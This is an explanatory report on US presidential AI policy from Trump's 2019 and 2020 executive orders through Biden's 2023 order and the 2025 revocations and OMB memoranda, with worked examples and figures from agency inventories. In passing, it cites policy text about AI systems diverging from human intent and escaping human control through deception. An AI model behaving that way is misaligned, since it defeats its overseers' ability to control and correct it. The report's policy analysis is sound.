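# Trump's executive orders on AI, from "trustworthy AI" (2019–2020) to "removing barriers" (2025)

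## The 2019 order: leadership in AI and public trust

In his first presidential term, Donald Trump signed two executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI), one in February 2019 on American leadership in AI and one in December 2020 on trustworthy AI in the federal government. Joe Biden signed an order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The first-term orders combine leadership with public trust, privacy and civil liberties, while the 2025 documents are about dominance, a race with rivals and freedom from ideological bias.

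An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal officials. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that it requires them to take or stop some action. The president can use an order to set agencies' priorities, give them deadlines and tell them how to use powers that Congress has already granted. An order cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Under Section 10 of the 2019 order, agencies must act within existing law and available funds, and nobody can go to court to enforce the order.

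Two bodies did much of the follow-up work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, uses memoranda to tell agencies how to carry out presidential policy. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important draft regulations before agencies issue them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. NIST is "a nonregulatory agency", according to its own news release, reposted by ComplexDiscovery, so companies have to follow its publications only if a law, regulation or contract requires it.

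### What Trump told agencies to do

The policy statement at the head of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) starts from the premise that the United States already leads the world in AI research and deployment. It commits the government to "sustain and enhance" that lead through a programme called the American AI Initiative. Five principles follow. The country must:

- drive technical breakthroughs;
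- develop standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment;
- train workers;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and American values;
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from adversaries.

The order gives agencies six objectives for carrying out these principles: investment in research, access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to using AI, standards that make AI less vulnerable to attack and support public confidence, training, and a plan to protect the American advantage.

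Most of the order's duties require agencies to give AI higher priority within their existing activities. Research agencies had to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals and, within 90 days of each appropriation, report which programmes the priority covered and how much they would spend. Trump named no sum; agencies were to budget whatever was "appropriate for this prioritization". Such instructions can still influence spending. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser most closely associated with the order, explained that a joint memo with OMB's director sets the research priorities, which then inform budgets across the agencies.

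All agencies had to review their data and models for material that outside researchers could use. Six of them, including the Defense and Energy departments, also had to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers where appropriate. Agencies that fund education had to favour AI within existing fellowship and service programmes, with preference for American citizens. The national security adviser had 120 days to deliver a plan, which could be classified, to protect American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

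Reducing barriers was already an aim of the 2019 order, before "removing barriers" appeared in the title of the January 2025 order. The 2019 order calls for it three times, each time with a protection attached. The second principle concerns barriers to "safe testing and deployment". The third objective is to reduce barriers while protecting American technology, economic and national security, civil liberties, privacy and values, and the instruction to OMB repeats most of that list. However, the section on federal data requires agencies to identify "any barriers to, or requirements associated with" wider access, and it lists privacy and civil liberty protections first. The order contains no rule for cases where a protection is itself the barrier.

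Under the order, the country must foster public trust in AI "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". People who distrust a technology will be slow to adopt it, and the country then loses the growth and security that the policy statement promises. On this reasoning, public trust is a means to leadership. The White House fact sheet of the same day is more absolute, stating that AI must not compromise "American values, civil liberties, or freedoms".

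The main dangers the order names are that rival states will acquire American technology, that malicious actors will exploit AI systems, and that data will be released or combined in ways that harm privacy or security. It does not mention algorithmic discrimination, job losses, surveillance, the use of AI as a weapon by criminals or terrorists, or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Its reference to "safe testing" implies that some systems may be unsafe, but it does not explain how they might fail.

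### The administration's case and the question of money

Kratsios made the fullest public argument for the policy. According to Tech Policy Press (2025), he joined the White House as deputy chief technology officer in 2017, became chief technology officer in 2019 and returned in the second term as director of its science office. On 21 May 2019, he spoke in Paris at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. LittleSis' page *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859* reproduces the speech. He argued that rushing into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments. He also argued that rules should be based on facts rather than fear, and that governments could gather those facts only if they let companies innovate first.

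The argument depends mostly on that last step. The step is persuasive when harm is visible and reversible, because a regulator can then watch for it and correct it. It is much less persuasive when the people harmed cannot tell that software was responsible, because deployment alone will not produce the evidence a regulator needs.

The next day the United States joined 41 other countries in adopting the OECD's AI principles. Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department, in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), presented them as matching the 2019 order. The two overlap on research, workforce and democratic values, but the five OECD principles also cover transparency and the accountability of those who build and run AI systems, and the order contains no equivalent duties. The principles are not legally binding, but National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles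 for artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes Anne Carblanc, an OECD official, as saying that the Americans made compromises throughout the negotiation. An OECD official also told the paper that Washington wanted to keep some control over international technology agreements and worried that Europe had become the world's rule-setter since its data protection law. Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", much like Trump's order, but thought the United States was better off joining than staying out.

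American business groups welcomed the order. Business Roundtable's *Business Leaders Applaud Administration's AI Initiative* (2019) praised the renewed commitment to research, and the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, said the order would help American firms keep their advantage while China pushed to dominate the field.

Critics complained most often about funding. In an Associated Press story published by Talking Points Memo as *Trump Signs Artificial Intelligence Investment Plan Without Funding Details* (2019), the MIT professor Erik Brynjolfsson warned that other countries, "especially China", were investing more aggressively and closing the gap. Kate Crawford of New York University's AI Now Institute found the order too light on detail and wanted the administration to take ethical problems seriously. *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order*, from the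 Washington think tank Brookings, compared $1.1 billion of unclassified federal spending on AI with $150 billion committed by China, though the Chinese figure covers ten years. Brookings predicted that the initiative "likely will fall flat" without new funding.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, praised the opening of federal data in a statement from his office (2019) but criticised a "laissez-faire approach" that he said gave too little thought to misuse. The Washington Times (2019) also quoted his complaint that the order treated the effect on workers "almost as an after-thought", leaving retraining to existing programmes. The order's workforce section does rely on existing federal fellowship and service programmes.

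The administration replied that appropriating money was up to Congress. That is legally correct, but a president can still request a specific amount, and Trump did so a year later. According to ExecutiveGov, his budget proposal for fiscal year 2021 would have doubled non-defence spending on AI research by 2022. Congress also passed the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and which the House Science Committee (2026) describes as directing key agencies' work. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

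### Standards for trustworthy AI

Section 6 of the order led to two documents that show what "trust" meant in practice. NIST delivered the first on 9 August 2019, a day before its 180-day deadline. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) is a plan for how federal agencies should help write technical standards, which in the United States is largely done by private bodies working by consensus. The plan covers nine areas, including safety, risk management, performance testing and trustworthiness. NIST's list for trustworthiness comprises accuracy, explainability, resilience, safety, reliability, objectivity and security.

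NIST acknowledged that the ability to analyse an AI system's decisions and gauge its trustworthiness "is limited", and that it was unclear whether the science could support standards on ethical and social questions. Timing also mattered, because a standard that comes too early can freeze an immature technology, while one that comes too late may fail against products that already hold the market. NIST therefore recommended better coordination among agencies, research into measuring trustworthiness, partnerships with industry and more work with like-minded countries, but its plan placed no requirements on AI developers.

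### How regulators were to weigh a new rule

OMB took longer to finish its part. Trump had given it the same 180 days to write guidance for agencies that regulate private uses of AI, and had required it to publish a draft first, "to help ensure public trust". The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), came out in January 2020, when Russell Vought was OMB's acting director. He signed the final version, memorandum M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, two weeks after the presidential election.

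Agencies, Vought wrote in the final *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), must avoid any action that "needlessly" hampers AI innovation, and must not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard". Where no uniform national standard is essential, they should consider not regulating. Where state laws are inconsistent or burdensome enough to prevent a national market, they may use their own powers against them. Ten principles then guide any agency that is thinking of acting:

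- public trust
- public participation
- scientific integrity
- risk assessment
- benefits and costs
- flexibility
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

The guidance therefore covers discrimination, which the order does not mention. An appendix also warns that an AI's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause unintended harm, a danger familiar from AI safety research. The draft had included a sentence expressly excluding "strong" or "general" AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across many kinds of task. Vought dropped that sentence from the final text but kept the focus on "narrow" AI, which does specialised tasks.

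Other changes between the draft and the final version supported regulation in some cases and favored permitting AI in others. Vought added that a rule that reduces accidents can increase trust and so help the industry. He also added that if an AI application lowers a risk people would otherwise face, regulations "presumably should permit" it.

Suppose the Department of Transportation is considering a rule for driverless taxis. It must first state the problem, for instance that passengers cannot judge how safe a car is, and check whether federal, state or local law already deals with it. It must ask whether guidance, a pilot programme or a voluntary standard would work instead, and should if possible consult the public before proposing anything. If a rule still looks necessary, the department estimates the costs and benefits of each version, in physical units and in money.

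In an invented example, a city's taxis cover 10 million miles a year. Human drivers injure 10 people per million miles, and driverless cars injure 6. One possible rule requires a safety driver in every driverless car, which cuts their injury rate to 5 but makes them so expensive that they cover only half the miles. Another rule caps the injury rate at 5 and lets the company choose how to meet it, and driverless cars then cover 9 million miles.

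| Option | Injuries from driverless cars | Injuries from human drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driverless cars | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Driverless cars, no new rule | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Safety driver in every car | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Cap on the injury rate | 45 | 10 | 55 |

The safety-driver rule makes each driverless car safer but leaves more people hurt than no rule would, because it keeps human drivers on the road. The cap prevents five injuries a year compared with no rule. The department would put a money value on those five injuries, compare it with the cost of compliance, and describe the effects it could not quantify, such as passengers' loss of privacy. Because a taxi can kill someone, the department would also consider back-up systems and how to detect and correct failures. If OIRA classed the draft rule as significant, other affected agencies could comment on it.

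All of this depends on knowing the injury rates. Where nobody has measured them, the department will struggle to show that a rule is necessary, and Vought wanted agencies to consider new regulation only once they had decided that it was. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* mainly objected that the ten principles, though sound in themselves, work as a checklist that an agency must complete before it may regulate, with no comparable account of the harm of doing nothing. Brookings thought Vought's preference for sector-specific rules proportionate to risk was sensible. It also said some regulators already needed new rules, including the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices that change as they learn from new data.

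The criticism seems right that the memorandum favoured AI. Agencies already weighed costs and benefits under a 1993 order, which Vought cites throughout, but M-21-06 added a presumption in favour of AI. The next administration would decide how binding that presumption was, since agencies' plans for following the memorandum were due on 17 May 2021, almost four months after Biden took office.

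## The 2020 order: nine principles for the government's own AI

Trump signed his second AI order on 3 December 2020, a month after losing the election and sixteen days after Vought finished the guidance on regulating private AI. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) covers the government's own use of AI. It opens with examples of how agencies were already using AI, such as detecting fraud and modelling the weather, and encourages them to continue.

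According to the 2020 order, adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust", so agencies must use it in ways that earn trust and protect privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and American values. The 2019 order made much the same argument about the country as a whole, but its list did not include civil rights. The addition matters because civil rights law forbids discrimination and federal agencies decide who receives benefits. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020) also presented the 2020 order as a signal to the world of American commitment to AI "underpinned by democratic values".

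The link between trust and adoption is weaker for a government than for a business, because a veteran who distrusts the Department of Veterans Affairs' software can't switch to another department the way a customer can switch banks. Public distrust slows an agency mainly through Congress, the courts and the press, which can act only if they know which AI the agency is using. The order's disclosure rules are therefore at least as important as its principles.

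### The nine principles

Agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles when they design, develop, buy or use AI. In plain words, an agency's AI must be:

1. lawful, and respectful of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
2. worth having, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks;
3. accurate and reliable, in the kind of task for which its developers trained it;
4. safe, secure and able to withstand manipulation;
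5. understandable to experts, users and, where appropriate, others;
6. traceable, with clear human responsibilities and good records;
7. subject to regular tests, with a means of switching it off;
8. open to Congress and the public, as far as law and practicality allow;
9. backed by safeguards that the agency audits, and by trained staff.

The second principle tells agencies to "seek opportunities" to use AI where the benefits "significantly" outweigh the risks and the agency can assess and manage those risks. It therefore promotes adoption as well as limiting it. A system with large benefits but unknown risks fails the test. Vought's guidance on private AI had required regulators to show that a rule was necessary, whereas this principle requires the agency to satisfy itself about the system. It gives no method for deciding what counts as "significantly".

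The fifth principle requires that people be able to understand both how a system operates and what it produces. The order names experts and users, who will usually be agency staff. The people the system makes predictions about are covered, if at all, by the phrase "others, as appropriate".

The seventh principle is the closest the order comes to a rule about control. It requires agencies to test each application regularly against all nine principles. It only recommends, using "should" rather than "shall", that they keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any application whose performance or results depart from its intended use. Because the trigger is observed behaviour, an agency does not have to work out why a system is misbehaving before turning it off.

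### The procedure

Each agency had 30 days to name an official responsible for carrying out the principles, and OMB had 180 days to publish a roadmap of the policy guidance it planned to write. The rest of the procedure centres on the use-case inventory, a yearly public list of an agency's AI uses:

1. Within 60 days of the order, the council of federal chief information officers publishes the criteria and format for the inventories.
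2. Within 180 days of that, and every year afterwards, each agency lists its current and planned uses of AI, leaving out classified and sensitive ones.
3. While making the list, the agency reviews the AI it already operates for anything inconsistent with the order.
4. Within 60 days of finishing the inventory, it shares the list with other agencies, and within 120 days it publishes it, both as far as practicable.
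5. Within the same 120 days, it writes a plan to bring each inconsistent application into line or retire it, and its responsible official approves the plan.
6. It must then "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, with the resources it already has.

If the council had issued its guidance on the last day allowed, agencies would have had until late May 2022, almost 18 months after the order, to finish the first round of repairs. But each agency's time began only when the council issued the guidance, which is dated October 2021, about eight months after the deadline.

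Nobody outside the agency has to approve its plan, and the order requires agencies to publish only their inventories. Readers of an inventory can see that a system exists, but not whether the agency found a fault in it.

### An example: screening benefit claims

Just over half of the Social Security Administration's listed AI uses (17) support public services and benefits processing, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

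Suppose an agency receives 100,000 disability claims a year, 95,000 of them valid, and takes 60 days to decide each one. It then installs software that sends 90,000 claims to a fast track, where staff decide them in 10 days, and flags the other 10,000 for a closer check that takes 90 days. The invented figures below show how the software treats valid claims.

| Language of claim | Valid claims | Valid claims flagged | Share flagged |
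|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75,000 | 3,000 | 4% |
| Spanish | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% |
| All | 95,000 | 6,000 | 6.3% |

About 89,000 people with valid claims get an answer 50 days sooner, and 6,000 wait 30 days longer. An official could reasonably decide that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks. But the software flags valid Spanish claims almost four times as often as valid English ones, which the overall figure of 6.3% doesn't show. That disparity could breach civil rights law, and therefore the first principle. If the developers trained the software only on English claims, the agency is also breaking the third. Unless staff can see why the software flagged a claim, they will have trouble finding the cause of the disparity.

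The agency lists the software in its inventory, finds the disparity in its review and has 120 days to approve a plan. The plan might be to retrain the software on Spanish claims and retest it, or to retire it and go back to the old queue. The agency then has another 180 days to try to carry out the plan. The order does not expressly require the agency to suspend the software in the meantime, although the off switch in the seventh principle would allow it to.

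The order offers little direct help to a claimant whose benefits payment is late because software flagged her claim. None of the nine principles requires the agency to tell her about the flag or give her an appeal, and the order creates no rights she could enforce in court. She would have to rely on benefits and civil rights law.

### What the order leaves out

The order excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which had already adopted their own ethical principles, as well as any AI in defence or national security systems elsewhere in government. The exclusion covers some of the government's most consequential uses of AI. A photo caption in the Brookings report cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude model to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

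The order also excludes research and development, though its principles should inform research aimed at future government applications. It does not cover AI inside common commercial products "such as word processors or map navigation systems" either. That exception was minor in 2020, but by 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some agencies began to publish a separate list of their commercial AI products in 2025.

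Private developers have no duties under the order. But it covers systems that agencies buy or that contractors build for them, so a federal contract may require a company to follow the principles. The principles don't apply when a company sells the same screening software to a private insurer.

### How far agencies carried it out

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) examined the government's record two years after the order. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a detailed review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The auditors picked 18 requirements from the two Trump orders, Vought's guidance and a 2020 statute. Six applied to agencies with government-wide roles and 12 to individual agencies. The auditors compared these requirements with the plans and documents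 of 23 large civilian agencies.

Twenty of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, and three reported none. About 200 of those uses were in operation. Five inventories were comprehensive, and the other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting a use's stage of development. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten agencies had met every requirement that applied to them individually, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

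The failures at the centre of government were probably more damaging. OMB still had not issued the government-wide guidance on buying and using AI that the 2020 statute had required by September 2021. Agencies therefore had little official help in applying the nine broad principles. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agreed with theirs, while OMB accepted one and disputed another, saying it had recently acted.

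### The inventories since then

OMB published the latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Agencies were originally due to post their lists by 2 December 2025, but a 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline to 28 January 2026. OMB does not appear to have published a consolidated inventory for 2026 by early December of that year.

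Reports of growth since 2024 differ because they start from different totals for that year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from 1,757 uses and gets an increase of 105%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) starts from 2,133, which makes the increase 69%, the figure Brookings also reports.

| Inventory | Uses listed | Source |
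|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | about 1,200 | GAO |
| 2023 | about 700 (a fifth of the 2025 total) | Brookings |
| 2024 | 1,757 or 2,133 | GovExec; CDO Magazine |
| 2025 | 3,611 | GovExec |

These totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA had one of the two highest counts in fiscal year 2022, disclosed only 18 uses in 2024, and listed 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its AI strategy nor its use of AI had changed much, and that the new list included research projects it had previously left out. Some of the growth is real, however. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000, and GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before.

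The inventories have made some contentious uses public. Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, for example, look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. But the lists do not cover AI work by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body Trump set up in 2025. Some agencies fail to give each use a permanent identifier, which makes it hard to check whether they repaired a system, retired it or renamed it. Agencies marked about 9% of the 2025 entries as retired, but a system can be retired for reasons unrelated to the principles.

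Information about risk is the weakest part of the record. OMB's 2025 rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, meaning uses where AI is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Brookings counted 445 of them, and more than 85% of those in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing risk. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. The benefits agency in the example could argue that its software falls outside the definition because a caseworker decides every claim, even though a flag adds 80 days to the wait.

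Friedler also noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has most of the high-impact uses, published less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protects veterans. The department may be taking as much care as before, but the public cannot tell, which is a serious defect in a policy that rests on public trust. Smaller agencies have trouble too. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better and to set up an AI governance board.

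### What Congress took from the order

Congress put part of the order into law in the *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), which passed that December as part of the yearly defence bill. The act requires OMB to "consider" the order's principles when it writes guidance on agencies' use of AI, along with the work of a national commission on AI and the views of civil rights experts, academics and industry. OMB could consider all of these and still depart from the nine principles.

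The act's inventory requirement is firmer than the order's. OMB must require every agency except the Defense Department to keep a list of its current and planned AI uses, share it and publish it where practicable. This duty lasts five years and expires by February 2028. The act also required OMB to find a way to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which affects private suppliers more directly than the order does. Congress left out the order's review of existing systems and the duty to repair or retire those that fail it.

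The order appears to still be in force in December 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office but left this one in place, and his officials continue to cite it. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* describes the lists as consistent with Section 5 of the order, and the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), updated in May, cites both the order and the act as the reasons the agency must keep one. If a president revoked the order, the act would still require the public lists until it expires. But the general duty to repair or retire faulty systems would end, leaving OMB's narrower rule that agencies must stop high-impact uses that lack the minimum safeguards.

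## January 2025: Biden's order revoked and barriers redefined

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) imposed duties on private AI developers, which neither of Trump's first-term orders had done. Its eight principles address many of the same topics as those orders and add consumer protection, job quality, and equity, meaning fair treatment for groups that have often lacked it.

Section 4.2 affected AI companies most directly. It told the Commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand regular reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples are models that help amateurs make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or escape human control through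 deception. The 2019 order mentions none of these dangers. Companies had to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company did in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days. Section 4.2 required only disclosure. Companies had to report poor test results to the government, but the section gave officials no power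 to stop a model's release.

### From an Iowa rally to the party platform

Trump began promising to scrap the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which The Washington Times (2024) dates to December 2023, he said he would cancel it "on day one" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he also accused Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas of using AI to censor political speech. His complaint was about speech, not the reporting duty, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

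Trump did think AI was dangerous, calling it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in a Fox Business interview published on 2 February 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). His example was a fake video in which he appeared to promote a product. On Logan Paul's podcast, which Spectrum News 13 (2024) dates to 13 June, he imagined a fake video of a president announcing a nuclear launch, which might provoke a rival into striking first. He said he had asked Elon Musk whether the rival could tell that the video was fake, and according to TIME, Musk said no. Biden's order had addressed this risk by committing the government to help develop labels for AI-generated content.

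The Republican platform of July 2024 committed the party to repealing Biden's order. It called the order "dangerous", said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that "human flourishing" was a subtle but harmful departure from the established language of human rights and civil liberties. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on Biden's order, said people should worry if the campaign thought the order's national security safeguards were radical liberal ideas. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed repeal. He argued that the order burdened small firms with new rules when existing ones were enough, and risked losing America's lead to China.

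### Two orders in one week

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, where it is item (ggg) in a long list of rescissions. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that Trump also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity, one of which contained the definition of algorithmic discrimination that agencies had been using.

The revocation left a gap. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains, it cancelled Biden's order but did not deal with what agencies had already done under it. Trump turned to that on 23 January in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which has three main instructions:

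1. Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser must review everything agencies did under Biden's order. Agencies must then suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructs the new policy, as far as the law allows, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.
2. OMB must revise Biden's two memoranda on federal AI, M-24-10 on use and M-24-18 on purchasing, within 60 days.
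3. The same three advisers must produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) conflates the two orders. It says the 23 January order revoked Biden's, although that order refers to Biden's as already "revoked". Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that the new order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. That seems accurate, because apart from the review and the revisions, the order leaves nearly all the substance to the Action Plan.

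### How the wording changed

The 2019 order promised to "sustain and enhance" America's "leadership position" in AI, and the January 2025 order promised to "sustain and enhance" "America's global AI dominance". Dominance implies that no other country comes close, whereas a country can lead while others also do well. The change is only partial, since "dominance" appears once in the 2025 order and "leadership" is still in its title and statement of purpose.

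The meaning of "barriers" changed between the 2019 and 2025 orders. In 2019 the barriers were obstacles to testing, deploying and using AI, and each call to reduce them was paired with a protection. In 2025 they are "certain existing AI policies and directives", in practice those of the Biden administration, and the call to remove them is not paired with a protection. Some of the policies under review were themselves protections. The 2019 order left open what to do when a protection is a barrier, but under the 2025 order the presumption is that it should be removed.

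The 2019 order refers to civil liberties, privacy and American values, while the 2025 order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The focus thus shifts mostly from what AI might do to people to the political content of the systems. The 2025 order does not define "ideological bias" or explain how to measure it. It uses the words "safe" and "trustworthy" only when citing the title of Biden's order, and does not mention "privacy", "civil liberties" or "risk".

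These omissions are suggestive, but the order is less than two pages long and mostly directs others to write documents. It also leaves both first-term orders in force, and the fact sheet presents it as building on them and praises the 2020 order for fostering public trust. OMB's treatment of Biden's memoranda is better evidence of the policy.

### What OMB kept and what it dropped

Russell Vought, once again OMB's director, signed both replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, he tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. He also brings back vocabulary missing from the January order by requiring agencies to use "trustworthy AI", manage its risks, and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

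M-25-21 is about a third shorter than Biden's M-24-10. Friedler, who contributed to M-24-10, and Selbst compared the two memoranda closely and found more continuity than they expected.

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One "high-impact" category |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
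| Systems without the safeguards | Stop using them | Stop using them |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Telling people a system has affected them negatively | Required | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out | Required | Dropped, except in pilots where possible |
| Unequal results | Reduce them if unlawful, harmful or inequitable | Look for breaches of civil rights law and mitigate "appropriately" |
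| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Under both memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. Brookings credits the new version with explicitly requiring agencies to disclose waivers publicly. But Vought removed election systems and many educational uses, such as software that detects cheating, from the list of uses that agencies must presume need safeguards. He also cut a sentence requiring agencies to show that AI suits a task better than the alternatives, though they must still compare its expected benefits with their existing processes. Friedler and Selbst say they often cannot tell whether such a cut was meant to change policy or only to shorten the text.

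The changes affect the disability claimant in the earlier example, whose valid claim the software flagged for a slow check. Processing benefit claims is on the new list, so if the software is a principal basis for the decision, the agency must test and monitor it. She can still appeal, but nobody has to tell her that software delayed her claim, so she may not know there is a flag to contest.

She is also worse off if she is one of the Spanish-speaking applicants whom the software flagged disproportionately. Under M-24-10 the agency had to reduce a harmful disparity even if it was legal, while M-25-21 focuses on violations of existing law. Later in April 2025, Trump issued an order rejecting "disparate impact", the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Friedler and Selbst think he misstated the law, and point out that this doctrine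 matters more for algorithms than the one covering deliberate discrimination.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18 and changed less than the first did. Brookings found that it kept most of the earlier principles, including competition among suppliers and attention to risk when buying. It strengthened one protection by barring suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. It also gave stronger preference to American products.

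Both memoranda rest partly on the 2020 order. Vought opens OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) with the order and requires purchasing teams to identify risks to its nine principles. He also narrows the exception for common commercial products. A word processor that suggests text is still exempt from the purchasing rules, but a product that an agency buys mainly for its AI probably isn't, so the rules should cover most chatbots. In M-25-21, he assigns the council of chief AI officers to advance the 2020 order's principles, which Biden's memorandum had not expressly done. Both memoranda also recommend his own guidance from November 2020 to agencies that regulate private AI.

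When it announced the memoranda, the White House (2025) promised less bureaucracy and "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A sceptic quoted by FedScoop accepted that the core requirements survived "on paper" but doubted that agencies would follow them faithfully. The 2025 inventories had gaps in their information about risk, which gave some support to that doubt.

### A break with safety, or continuity?

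Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest public sign of a break at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, when he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Six years earlier, Kratsios had also warned against heavy regulation in a Paris speech, but the United States joined the OECD's AI principles the next day.

Vance's words matched what had happened to the rules for developers. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports on large models routine, and WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* found no sign that the new administration would finish it. The immediate loss was probably modest because, as TIME pointed out, most leading companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety information voluntarily. But because the agreement was voluntary, a company could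 withhold embarrassing test results, which the government would most want to see.

Shortly before the OMB memoranda came out, the law firm WilmerHale pointed to continuity with Biden's AI policy. Trump had not rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which told agencies to adopt the technology quickly. He had also kept Biden's order of 14 January 2025 on building AI data centres on federal land, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*. Some AI companies were asking the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the testing body at NIST that grew out of Biden's revoked order. WilmerHale thought officials might decide that some central safety standards would make innovation easier.

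Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Faster military adoption of AI and more data centres serve the goal of "dominance" as well as they served Biden's aims, so the new administration could keep them without compromising its own goals. The companies' letters show what the industry wanted, not necessarily what Trump would do.

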